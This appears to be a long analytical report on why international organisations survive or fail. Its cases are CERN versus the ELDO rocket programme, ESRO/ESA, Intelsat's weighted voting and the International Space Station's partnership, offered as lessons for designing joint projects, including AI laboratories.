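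Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's case studies suggest that having its own income helps an organisation survive, a factor the statistics mostly miss. Seven countries founded the Bank for International Settlements in 1930, mainly to handle German war reparations, which stopped two years later. In 1944 the conference that created the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's liquidation. The bank survived because European central bankers lobbied for it and because it could pay for its activities without asking governments for money. The International Bureau of Education issued postage stamps during the Second World War to pay for sending books to prisoners. Financial independence is a promising explanation, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied only four cases in depth, and none of the studies in this group has tested it on a large sample.

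### When members leave

Governments announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022. To test whether withdrawals cause organisations to die, Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, not counting successions and mergers. Neither an ordinary withdrawal nor the number of members that left had a detectable effect on an organisation's risk of dying in the following year. Only 7% of the deaths came after any withdrawal. In 40% of withdrawals, the country later rejoined.

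After a founding member left, however, an organisation's risk of death was about five times higher, although the uncertainty ranges from less than twice to almost twenty times. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas concede that the departure may be a symptom of trouble. The International Tin Council existed to hold up the price of tin, but new technology and producers outside the council were pushing the price down. The United States and Brazil, both founders, did not sign its new agreement in 1982, and the council died in 1990, though it might well have died even if they had stayed.

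Surprisingly few organisations died after one of the largest economies withdrew, only five of 51. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011. All twelve survived, and it rejoined six. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the 1990s. It cut staff and restructured, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. By contrast, the International Bauxite Association collapsed after Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave.

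Most of these organisations could shrink when money ran short. Partners building a single machine can't cut back as easily, because a country that leaves may be the only one that knows how to make a particular component. These figures therefore probably understate the danger to a half-finished facility.

### Organisations that exist but do little

Survival is an imperfect measure of success because some organisations survive without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and classed around 52% as alive and functioning, around 10% as essentially dead, and nearly 38% as "zombies". Dijkstra and Debre describe zombies as organisations that continue to operate without making progress on their mandates. Counting every surviving organisation as a success would give a success rate of around 90%, rather than 52%.

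Gray found that active organisations tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and set policy independently. This fits Debre and Dijkstra's result, though they looked at the number of staff rather than their quality and independence. Gray's sample consists of economic organisations, so the 38% figure should not be applied to laboratories or standards bodies.

It can be hard to tell whether an organisation is still active. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, following Gray, cites the Arab Maghreb Union as one that stopped meeting in 1994 and became active again in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead because it has not met since 2007, although it still has a secretariat.

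In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past, and sorting the results into life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. This avoids rating a small committee poorly because it never met often. But a committee may meet more often because its project is in trouble, so more activity does not necessarily mean the project is delivering.

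None of these datasets measures cost or schedule, so a laboratory that opens ten years late at three times its budget still counts as a survivor. Most evidence about overruns comes from auditors, who look at one project at a time. The datasets also leave out projects between two countries and bodies whose main members are companies or volunteers, so they don't show how long an open-source project or an engineers' standards committee will last.

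### How leaving out failures changes the result

People looking for models to copy usually start with organisations that still exist. This produces survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticises research on NATO for this bias, because it seldom compares the alliance with those that dissolved.

Debre and Dijkstra's sample of 89 living organisations, 36 dead ones, and 25 successions and mergers shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 62 of the living ones do useful work, a figure invented for this example, and that governments discussed 50 more organisations but never founded them.

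| Which organisations are included | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those alive today | 62 | 89 | 70% |
| Living and dead | 62 | 125 | 50% |
| All 150, with successions and mergers as failures | 62 | 150 | 41% |
| All 150, with successions and mergers as successes | 87 | 150 | 58% |
| All 150 plus the 50 never founded, with successions and mergers as failures | 62 | 200 | 31% |

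The success rate ranges from 31% to 70%, depending only on what is counted. The right rate depends on the question. A government deciding whether to sign a finished treaty should ignore plans that never got that far, but a government about to spend three years negotiating should include them. No dataset lists those plans, so the last row is the hardest to fill in with real numbers.

The bias also affects conclusions about governance. Suppose that 71 of the 89 living organisations (80%) decide by consensus, and that 29 of the 36 dead ones (81%) did too. The rule then made no visible difference to survival, but someone who studied only the living organisations might conclude that consensus keeps organisations alive. They could find the mistake only by reading the charters of the dead ones.

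## Two European histories: the CERN laboratory and the ELDO rocket

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list of dead organisations includes ELDO, the European Launcher Development Organisation, whose members tried to build a rocket to launch satellites. ELDO officially began in 1964, and its members gave up in 1973 without having put a satellite into orbit. Six of its seven members (Belgium, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) had also helped found CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which began in 1954 and still operates. The seventh, Australia, provided ELDO's first launch site. Because the members were so similar, differences between the governments can explain little of the difference in results. But the two organisations had both different rules and different tasks, so it is hard to separate the effects of each.

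### The rules of the laboratory

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to purely scientific research, with "no concern with work for military requirements", and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Members amended the text in 1971, and the voting and payment rules below come from that version.

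Each state has one vote in the CERN Council, and a simple majority settles most questions. The convention requires larger majorities for important decisions: two-thirds of the states voting to adopt a budget, two-thirds of all members to start a new programme, and a unanimous vote to admit a new member. Among the twelve founding states, the five smallest could therefore block a new programme that the seven largest wanted. These requirements resemble Buchanan and Tullock's advice to use different rules for different kinds of decision.

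Members pay in proportion to their average national income over the latest three years with available statistics, and the Council revises the shares every three years. The Council can cap a member's share or reduce it for a poorer country. A member that falls about two years behind on payments loses its vote, unless the Council decides the cause was beyond the member's control.

CERN's Council appoints a director-general, who runs the laboratory with a single international staff. Neither the director-general nor the staff may seek or accept instructions from a government, and each member state agrees not to influence them. Governments pay into a central fund, and the director-general's managers award the contracts. This gives CERN's managers design authority over the accelerators.

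These rules gave national treasuries less control than they wanted. Krige and Russo (1994) recount in *Reflections on Europe in Space* that in the early 1960s the British Foreign Office was frustrated that its own delegates could not restrain CERN's budgets. It proposed that governments agree on a spending limit among themselves and bypass the Council. CERN's managers and a core of scientists and civil servants on the Council defeated the plan. This was influence rather than capture, since they wanted the money for the accelerators that the convention had promised. Britain tried again in the 1980s and obtained an outside review. According to Turney's *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*, the panel's most urgent advice was to cut 500 of the 3,500 staff, which would have cost more in the short term.

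### Why governments wanted a laboratory

The usual history of CERN starts with scientists who wanted to rebuild European physics after the war. In 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in a message to a conference in Lausanne, and in 1950 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, adopted a resolution supporting regional laboratories. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski includes both texts among the founding documents.

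Konrad Seifert gives a revisionist account of CERN's founding in an essay arguing for an AI laboratory on the same model. He gives most of the credit to two other physicists, Edoardo Amaldi of Italy and Isidor Rabi of the United States. Amaldi wanted a European accelerator free of military control. Rabi, who drafted the UNESCO resolution, saw Amaldi's plan as a way to stabilise Europe in the American interest. According to Seifert, the French and Nordic plans had left out West Germany, which the US government wanted to include. It also expected a large laboratory without reactors to occupy Europe's physicists and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

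Seifert calls his own account close to propaganda and says he inferred it from about 20 hours of research. The founding documents confirm the order of events but not the American motives, so his explanation is best treated as a hypothesis. If he is right, CERN had a powerful sponsor outside its membership that wanted it to succeed and did not ask for a vote. ELDO's position was nearly the opposite, because the United States could launch European satellites itself, and the British government came to think this made a European rocket unnecessary.

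### The overrun of 2001

CERN's most serious financial crisis in recent decades concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the underground ring in which it collides protons. In September 2001 its managers revealed that costs were 850 million Swiss francs over the 2.6 billion budget, according to Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001). Magnet assembly had cost about 180 million more than expected, unplanned prototype magnets 150 million, outside contractors 150 million and computing 120 million. CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, said that only 480 million of the increase was for items in the original LHC budget, which would make the overrun 18% rather than 33%.

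The Council shared the blame. When it approved the LHC in 1996, it also cut CERN's budget by 900 million francs, with Germany pressing hardest, and the LHC budget included no reserve for unexpected costs. But the delegates were angry mainly because they had heard so late. The British delegate, Ian Halliday, asked why managers had given no warning, and a German delegate complained that the managers had started new programmes despite the tight budget.

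The Council froze part of the 2002 budget and appointed an outside committee under Robert Aymar, then head of the ITER fusion project. CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002) quotes the committee's finding of "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reports that the committee blamed managers, praised the staff and the machine's design, and made about twenty recommendations. One was to count salaries as part of a job's cost. CERN had left them out, which distorted the choice between doing a job in-house and paying a contractor. Another was to check spending regularly against the work completed.

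The Council accepted the recommendations and released the frozen money. Members had shown little enthusiasm for a requested 4% increase in contributions, so most of the money came from inside CERN. Managers planned to shut two older accelerators for 2005, moved engineers to the collider, cut research on future machines and spread payments until 2010. They also delayed the collider's opening from 2006 to 2007. The first protons circulated in 2008, and in 2012 physicists there announced that they had discovered the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades.

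The rules worked in that the Council, where each member had one vote, still investigated its own managers, and no member left. Cash contributions also helped, because managers could move money and people from one machine to another. Physicists who worked on other experiments bore much of the burden. Alvaro De Rújula, a CERN theorist, warned that cutting both research and development "may be suicidal".

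### Russia and the next collider

Russia was never a member state of CERN, but its institutes helped build the LHC's detectors, and CERN had worked with Soviet institutes during the Cold War. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. It let the cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024, but kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory in the Russian town of Dubna. CERN's openness depends partly on what its members' governments will accept.

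CERN also wants to build a much larger machine, the Future Circular Collider, which would cost about €16 billion according to WinFuture (*Nachfolger des LHC*, 2026). Feresin describes the scientific case as settled but not the funding (*Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, 2026). Canelli also thinks construction is far from guaranteed, and recalls that the US Congress cancelled a giant American collider in 1993 (*Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, 2026).

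Funding a new collider is a harder test for CERN than the LHC crisis was. It needs new money for decades, while in 2002 the members mainly had to let CERN rearrange money they had already agreed to pay. Under the convention, two-thirds of all members must approve a new programme, but each state chooses which programmes to join, so a majority cannot make a reluctant large contributor take part.

### Seven countries and one rocket

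ELDO began with Blue Streak, a ballistic missile that the British government cancelled in April 1960 and then offered to its neighbours as the first stage of a satellite rocket. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan hoped to salvage some of the investment and to show that Britain would be a good partner in the Common Market, which he wanted it to join. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, wanted access to British and, indirectly, American missile technology for France's nuclear forces. German engineers saw a respectable way back into rocketry after the V-2, the missile Germany used in the Second World War.

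ELDO's members divided work on the Europa rocket by country. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second, Germany the third and Italy the test satellite. Belgium supplied a guidance station, and the Netherlands the radio links that carried measurements from the rocket. Each government placed contracts with its own firms, and ELDO's secretariat did little beyond checking the firms' cost estimates. Krige and Russo cite a witness who said that each stage travelled to the launch site separately, with a national team that had written its own software to monitor it.

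Amaldi, who had worked hard for CERN, predicted the problem in December 1961, saying that any responsible person could see how hard it would be to match three stages and a satellite from four countries. But politicians also had expert support for joining ELDO. A German group of space scientists, engineers and industrialists unanimously recommended it, and Italy's leading rocket engineer came to support it too.

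| Flights | Date | Stages with working engines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 to F5 | 1964–66 | First | The British stage worked repeatedly |
| F6/1 and F6/2 | August and December 1967 | First and second | The French stage malfunctioned both times |
| F7 | November 1968 | All three | The German stage stopped after five seconds |
| F8 and F9 | July 1969 and June 1970 | All three | No satellite reached orbit |
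| F11 | November 1971 | All three, in the upgraded Europa II | Guidance failed and the rocket broke up |

ELDO's costs rose as its rockets failed. Krige and Russo (2000) follow the argument over costs through ELDO's minutes in *A History of the European Space Agency*. In July 1966 ministers set a ceiling of 626 million accounting units, each worth about one US dollar. The ceiling included a reserve of 107 million, of which 22 million remained eighteen months later. By May 1968 a working group expected the final cost to be between 710 and 770 million.

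Britain refused to pay anything above the ceiling, arguing that nobody had found an economically worthwhile use for the rocket. The secretariat then drew up a plan that saved 45 million, mostly by simplifying the test satellite and cancelling a launch. This took work away from Italy and Belgium, and both demanded compensation. In December 1968 Britain and Italy classed the next plan as a "further programme", a category that ELDO's convention allowed members to decline, and the Council could not pass a budget for 1969. The members settled four months later. Britain paid £11 million of the roughly £17 million it would otherwise have owed, and Italy's contribution fell by about 10 million units. Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands covered Italy's shortfall and accepted the cost of future overruns.

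### What the inquiry found in 1972

Europa II flew once, from French Guiana on 5 November 1971. After about 150 seconds the engines shut down and the first stage exploded. Investigators traced the failure to the inertial unit, which measures the rocket's motion and helps steer it (*Europa 2*, CNES, the French space agency). ELDO's Council asked a commission under General Robert Aubinière to examine the management as well as the fault.

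The commission reported that the secretariat had never had enough technical authority, because the founding governments had insisted on placing their own contracts. The secretariat was also badly organised, without a clear chain of command. No central team managed the whole rocket or took charge of fitting it together. Many contracts had incomplete specifications, and firms treated ELDO's staff as bureaucrats whose technical views they could ignore.

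The worst defect the commission described was in the German stage. The firms MBB and ERNO had each built part of its electrical system, and the wiring between the parts broke elementary rules, such as keeping weak signals away from strong ones and from the power supply. A third German firm was responsible for the whole stage but had not taken charge of the problem. The guidance computer was a prototype from a fighter aircraft programme, which had since replaced it. Badenoch adds in *Europe goes up with a bang* that the British supplier, Marconi, gave no further information about its units, and that the Germans who installed them did not know how they worked.

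The wiring fault arose between two firms in the same country, so dividing the rocket among nations cannot be the whole explanation. The project lacked a design authority at every level, including inside the German share.

Aubinière had a stake in the remedy, because he was about to become ELDO's secretary-general and his commission recommended giving the secretariat full control of the project. The wiring and the missing documents are still solid evidence of poor coordination. The commission thought that with this reform and another 21 to 27 million units, Europa II could fly again in the summer of 1973. Nobody tested that forecast, because on 27 April 1973 France and Germany agreed to stop the programme while the next rocket was on its way to the launch site.

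### What the founders of ESA changed

By then the same governments had a better example to follow in space. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), founded alongside ELDO, built scientific satellites and launched them on American rockets. Like CERN, it had a central budget and managers who placed the contracts. It launched three satellites in just over six months in 1968.

ESRO also copied American systems management, in which one project office controls the specifications, approves every change that affects another part, and reviews the design before the next stage of work begins. Johnson found in *The Secret of Apollo* that ELDO adopted such methods only haphazardly and lacked authority. NASA (2013) published a review of the book that credits systems management with helping ESRO build its satellites successfully.

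The European Space Agency (ESA) succeeded ESRO and ELDO in 1975, after governments had settled its main features in two package deals, in 1971 and 1973. SpaceNews quotes Roy Gibson, ESA's first director-general, as saying that the agency would have had a hard time starting without ESRO.

One change was that a single country now led each large programme and paid most of its cost. France proposed a new rocket, later called Ariane. The French space agency would take responsibility for it and appoint a French prime contractor, a firm that answers for the whole product and chooses the other suppliers. In late 1972 France asked its partners to pay 40% of the cost. Germany offered about 18.5%. Britain offered 1.8%, in return for a contract to build the guidance system and French money for a British-backed maritime satellite. Germany led Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the American space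 shuttle, and France contributed 10% of the cost.

The other change was to separate the programmes every member had to fund from those it could choose. All members pay for the science programme, and each decides whether to join others, such as rockets and communications satellites. The idea grew out of earlier quarrels. In 1968 Italy had refused to pay for two ESRO satellites that were over budget and gave its firms little work. In December 1970 France threatened to leave ESRO unless others accepted its terms, which included support for a European rocket, and Britain and Sweden threatened to leave too. Optional programmes let France build its rocket without forcing Britain to pay for it. The cost of a programme might still fall on the small countries if a large one stayed out, so the four largest members promised 70 million units a year between them for applications satellites from 1974 to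 1980.

Ariane flew successfully in 1979, which suggests that the new arrangements helped, but other things had also changed. French engineers had learned from Europa, the design relied largely on technology they already had, and France wanted the rocket enough to bear most of the risk.

### What fair return costs

ESA also inherited ESRO's rule of fair return. ESRO measured return with a coefficient, a country's share of the technically interesting contracts divided by its share of the budget, so a coefficient of 1 meant the two shares were equal. In the mid-1960s France's coefficient was about 2, Italy's was 0.75, and Spain's and Denmark's were between 0.3 and 0.4. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. ESRO responded by encouraging firms to bid as international consortia and, when bids were roughly equal, choosing the one that brought the coefficients closer to 1.

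Suppose a French firm offers an antenna for €10 million and a Danish firm offers an equivalent one for €11 million. If Denmark pays the agency €20 million a year and would otherwise leave, spending the extra €1 million is a cheap way to keep it. But if managers accept a 10% premium on half of a €1 billion programme, they spend an extra €50 million. They may also have to coordinate more firms than the work requires, which adds a cost the bids don't include.

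ELDO's austerity plan illustrates another drawback of assigning each member particular pieces of work. Managers cannot drop a piece without depriving a member of its return. Italy opposed simplifying the test satellite because the satellite was its part of the project. At CERN, managers could shut an accelerator for a year without taking away any one country's whole contribution.

Members of ESRO were also willing to pay extra for independence. Under a rule they confirmed in 1971, they would give priority to a European rocket if it cost no more than 125% of the American price. That premium bought protection against an American refusal to launch, so it was not a cost of fair return.

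### Other explanations for ELDO's failure

ESRO allows a closer comparison than CERN does, because its members worked in the same industry and the same years as ELDO's.

| | CERN | ESRO | ELDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who placed contracts | Central managers | Central managers | Each government, for its own part |
| Military interest | Excluded by the convention | Limited | Strong, because rockets can be missiles |
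| National alternatives | Few, once accelerators became very large | National satellites, or bilateral work with the US | National rockets, or American launches |
| Result | Still operating | Satellites in orbit; became part of ESA | No satellite in orbit |

The comparison favours governance as an explanation, but ESRO also had an easier job because it could buy a proven rocket and concentrate on the satellite. Technical difficulty accounts for some of ELDO's failures. The faults in 1967 and 1968 were inside the French and German stages, and a stronger secretariat might not have prevented them. Britain had been developing Blue Streak since the mid-1950s, whereas Germany started its space programme almost from nothing in 1961.

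A central agency doesn't guarantee that the parts will fit, either. In June 1996 ESA's first Ariane 5 failed, mainly because it carried a guidance unit from Ariane 4 that nobody had tested for the new rocket. The failure destroyed four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million, and Furniss quotes an ESA director who blamed faulty programme management. But Ariane 5 flew until 2023, so ESA was able to correct the kind of mistake that ended ELDO.

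Britain's refusal to pay weakened ELDO politically, but it explains little of the launch record. The French stage had failed twice before Britain announced its position in April 1968. The other members found more money, and the British first stage remained the most reliable part of the rocket. The refusal mattered more for ELDO's survival, because it left France and Germany paying more and then doubting whether the programme was worth it. Krige and Russo also point to France's decision to lead a new rocket and the US cancellation of a joint spacecraft that ELDO was to work on.

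The strongest rival explanation is that military and commercial stakes determined the rules. Rocket technology was useful for missiles, and firms expected it to win them other contracts. Because of the military use, neutral Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but stayed out of ELDO. Governments that placed their own contracts could control how much their partners learned. Krige and Russo add that British work on Blue Streak was so advanced that handing it to a new central office made little sense. On this account, the weak secretariat contributed to the failure, but the members had chosen it because a strong one would have needed access to the technology they were trying to protect.

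CERN's founders could give the director-general control over the machine partly because they had agreed to publish its results and do no weapons work. ELDO's members would have had to let an international office inspect their missile technology before giving it the same control. This difference limits what a later project could gain by copying CERN's convention.

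## Projects led by one country: Intelsat and the International Space Station

ESA's founders let one country lead each large programme. The United States had already taken the lead in Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, and it later led the International Space Station. Both projects succeeded, and in both the partners at first depended on the United States. At Intelsat that dependence shrank within a decade. On the space station, the United States also came to depend on one of its partners.

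### Why the United States shared its satellites

In early 1964 no European country could launch a communications satellite, and American officials expected no European satellite to compete with theirs for many years. The State Department called this a monopoly in its *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) and expected American bargaining power to be greatest while it lasted.

Forethought, which proposes Intelsat as a model for governing AI, explains why the United States looked for partners anyway. The government wanted a quick victory in the space race and a system that reached developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. It also wanted to prevent a private monopoly by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, whose plans favoured the busy routes to Europe. Finally, it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or allow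 others to build them, because a satellite call requires a station at each end.

The State Department's negotiators correctly predicted that the Europeans would let an American company run the system at first, and in return would demand assurances that American control would not last. The company was the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which Congress had authorised in 1962. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

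COMSAT wanted to bargain with countries one at a time, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together. The United States wanted Canada, Japan and Australia in the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans. It kept the United Nations and developing countries out because it expected them to favour one vote per country.

The allies also objected to an American plan to reserve about half of the system for military and other government use. In documents published by the US State Department, a British diplomat reports that the European governments considered the plan a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join such a system. Several of President Johnson's advisers opposed it too. The armed forces eventually set up separate satellites.

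### A company as manager

The members signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964. They estimated that the satellites would cost $200 million, and each member paid a fixed percentage, called its quota, which also determined its share of ownership and its votes. If costs rose above the estimate, a member could decline to pay more. Others could then pay in its place, and their quotas would grow accordingly.

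The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic, including domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including those domestic calls raised the American share because it counted calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. At talks in Geneva in June 1964, Soviet officials complained that this method gave the United States a majority while largely ignoring television. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

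COMSAT designed, bought and operated the satellites under general policies set by a committee of members. It chose the contractors, but the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required COMSAT and the committee to seek the best equipment at the best price, and to spread work in proportion to members' quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time.

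American firms won most of Intelsat's work. By 1972 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, and Intelsat spent 92% of its money there. Dividing share of spending by share of capital, roughly as ESRO did, gives a return of about 1.8 for the United States and 0.17 for the other members combined. Spain and Denmark had threatened to leave ESRO over returns about twice as high as 0.17.

### One vote, step by step

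Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the annex to the agreement lists 61.0%. The annex must be right, because its nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100% with 61.0% and to 99.1% with 60.1%.

Whether the American share started at 60.1% or 61.0% matters for American control. Countries that joined later could together receive at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion, to no less than 83% of their original size. A starting share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, just short of a majority, while 61.0% could have fallen only to 50.6%, close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports. The minimum follows from the cap on newcomers; the agreement does not state one.

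The committee was to seek unanimity and otherwise decide by a majority of votes cast, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. On fourteen subjects, including budgets, charges, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. For the first satellites and the basic global system, the margin on satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches dropped to 8.5 points if the committee had not decided within sixty days.

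With the United States holding 61.0 votes, a COMSAT proposal to give an American firm a large contract on the global system needs 73.5 votes at first and 69.5 after sixty days. Britain has 8.4 votes, France and Germany 6.1 each, the other Europeans 9.9 together, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0.

| In favour of the contract | Votes | First 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
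| United States, Canada, Australia | 67.5 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia, Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain, France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

The three non-European allies had exactly 8.5 votes. If they all sided with the United States, a united Europe could delay the contract for two months but not stop it. If even one of them refused, the United States needed a European vote. On matters where the margin stayed at 12.5, such as the rate charged for using the satellites, a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely. Britain, France and Germany could not do so by themselves, because the remaining allies had 18.4 votes.

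According to Forethought, the committee made most decisions unanimously. The voting arithmetic still matters, because members bargain knowing what would happen in a vote. The falling margin also reduced what Buchanan and Tullock call decision costs on the subjects where delay would have done the most harm.

### Coverage by 1969 and new terms in 1973

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965. The system covered every continent in 1969, in time for broadcasts of the Moon landing. The agreement had aimed for basic global coverage in late 1967, so the project was more than a year late, but it took only five years from the signing of the agreement.

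The interim agreement required the United States to convene talks on permanent terms, which began in February 1969 and lasted more than two years. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, and its text appears in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971). COMSAT kept a management contract for six more years, and then an international staff under a director general took over. Under the new agreement, votes on the board were based on actual use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes.

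Major decisions on Intelsat's board needed the support of at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes. A member with 40% of the votes could block a decision under this rule. But the agreement also let the board pass a decision if all but three governors agreed, regardless of how many votes they held. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States, which ended the absolute veto it had held since 1964.

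By the mid-1980s COMSAT held 24% of the votes, still the largest share (Goodale, *The New Cable-TV Act*). Intelsat had lost some of its traffic to domestic satellites in the 1970s, and it lost more to regional systems in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan determined that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were "required in the national interest" (White House, *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*). Fibre-optic cables then took over telephone calls on the busiest routes.

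Intelsat found it hard to respond to competition because it had to charge the same rates everywhere, so when it cut prices on rich routes, it had to cut them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the American government also had less reason to pay for influence through satellites. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, and four private equity firms bought it in 2005, according to SpaceNews.

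### Capture or the price of speed?

The interviewee in *Abbott Washburn*, an oral history from COMSAT History, called early Intelsat "very much a creature of the United States". But the United States mostly led Intelsat rather than capturing it. The allies knew the terms when they signed, and the terms had to be renegotiated within a few years, which ended both the American majority and the American manager's role. Meanwhile, Intelsat made progress toward all of its members' stated aims, including service to poorer countries.

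The distribution of contracts is harder to judge because American firms had a large technical lead, so an impartial buyer might also have spent most of the money in the United States. COMSAT did favour its own laboratories for research, but the other members had enough influence to correct this. Outside contracts rose from 13% to 50% of research spending between 1968 and 1972 only because those members pressed for them.

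The strongest evidence of capture concerns satellite launches. In November 1968 the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management advised refusing to launch any foreign communications satellite that did not fit Intelsat's objectives. Its memorandum, *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), argued that large users would otherwise build their own systems and neglect small countries. It also described launches as the one area where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat. In another document from the National Archives, an official recommended instructing COMSAT to vote against a European regional satellite.

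Under the interim agreement, this policy at least matched the stated purpose, because every member had signed up to a single global system. The 1973 terms let members build separate international systems after consulting Intelsat, whose assembly could only make recommendations. The United States had tried and failed to make these binding. In 1971, however, it told the Europeans that it would launch a regional satellite only if two-thirds of the members approved. It thus used its partners' dependence on American rockets to enforce a rule they had rejected. That comes close to capture, and it gave France a further argument for building Ariane.

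The 1984 decision weakens the claim that the United States was simply defending the common system. The United States had opposed European rivals to that system, but it supported rivals once American companies wanted to compete.

### The space station's partners

Fifteen governments signed the agreement for the International Space Station in January 1998. The station has five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries acting through ESA. The partners have no weighted votes. Each owns the modules it supplies and keeps legal control over them.

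The agreement gives the United States the lead role. NASA manages the overall programme, oversees how the parts fit together and sets the overall safety requirements, which gives it much of the design authority that ELDO's secretariat lacked. The agencies sit on joint boards that try to reach consensus. If a board cannot do so in time, its NASA chair can decide, but may not take away rights the agreements give a partner.

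The partners also agreed to avoid exchanging money where they could. In return for NASA launching its laboratory, Columbus, on the space shuttle, Europe supplied two connecting modules built in Italy. It covered its share of the common running costs with cargo flights and later with parts for Orion, NASA's new crew capsule. Partners similarly receive rights to use the station in return for their contributions. Outside the Russian segment, NASA has 76.6% of shared resources such as crew time, Japan 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. Russia keeps the use of its own segment.

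Barter, like other in-kind contributions, obscures the total cost. In 1998 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that the station would cost the United States about $96 billion over its lifetime, including shuttle flights. NASA's inspector general later found that the United States had spent nearly $75 billion by the end of 2013.

### How the leader came to depend on Russia

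The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to use its experience with space stations and partly to keep its rocket engineers in civilian work. Russia agreed to supply Zvezda, the module with the station's first living quarters and main engines. The Russian government then ran short of money, and Zvezda reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late. Crews could not live on the station without it. NASA paid for a backup module that could have steered the station, but never launched it.

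The dependence grew when NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, leaving Russia's Soyuz capsules as the only way to carry astronauts to the station. NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had bought 70 seats for flights between 2006 and 2020, at an average of about $55 million each, and that the price had risen from about $21 million to $86 million. Russia could raise the price because NASA had no other way to reach a station on which it had already spent tens of billions of dollars. SpaceX, an American company, ended the monopoly when it flew its first crew in May 2020.

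Russia also depended on the United States. Its segment draws power from the American solar arrays, and American gyroscopes keep the station pointed in the right direction without using fuel. Thin air slowly drags the station down, and Russian engines and cargo ships provided most of the boosts that raised its orbit again.

This mutual dependence survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. ESA gave up a joint Mars mission with Russia that year, but the space station kept flying. The Mars rover was still on the ground and could wait for other partners, while the station had people aboard. In July 2022 NASA and Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, agreed to exchange seats without payment, so that an American would fly on each Soyuz and a Russian on American capsules. If either country had to ground its spacecraft, both would still have someone aboard to run their equipment. Days later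 the new head of Roscosmos announced that Russia would leave after 2024, but Russia stayed, and in 2023 it committed to remaining until at least 2028.

Air has leaked since 2019 from a small tunnel in Zvezda, a Russian module of the International Space Station. NASA's inspector general reported in 2024 that the rate had reached 3.7 pounds a day that April. NASA and Roscosmos had not agreed on the cause or on how large a leak would be too dangerous. Although NASA leads the project, it cannot order a repair because the tunnel belongs to Russia.

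### Who could afford to leave

| | Intelsat under the 1964 terms | International Space Station |
|---|---|---|
| Notice required | Three months | One year |
| What a leaving member owes | Its unpaid dues and a share of the cost of contracts already signed | Whatever the partners negotiate; Canada must leave its equipment usable |
| What it loses | Its votes and its say over contracts | Its laboratory, or access to it |
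| What the others lose | A payer, whose share they take over | Possibly the engines or the power supply |

Most Intelsat members could leave with little loss to themselves, but their departure would also have done little harm, because the United States supplied the technology and the rockets. Threatening to leave therefore gave them little influence. The Europeans gained a credible alternative only when they began to build their own satellites and launchers. An American departure would have done Intelsat far more harm, which gave the United States influence beyond its 61 votes.

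Either of the space station's two largest partners could make the project unworkable by leaving, but it would wreck its own investment in doing so. Smaller partners such as Europe and Japan have less leverage. They could stop paying, but they rely on others to carry their astronauts.

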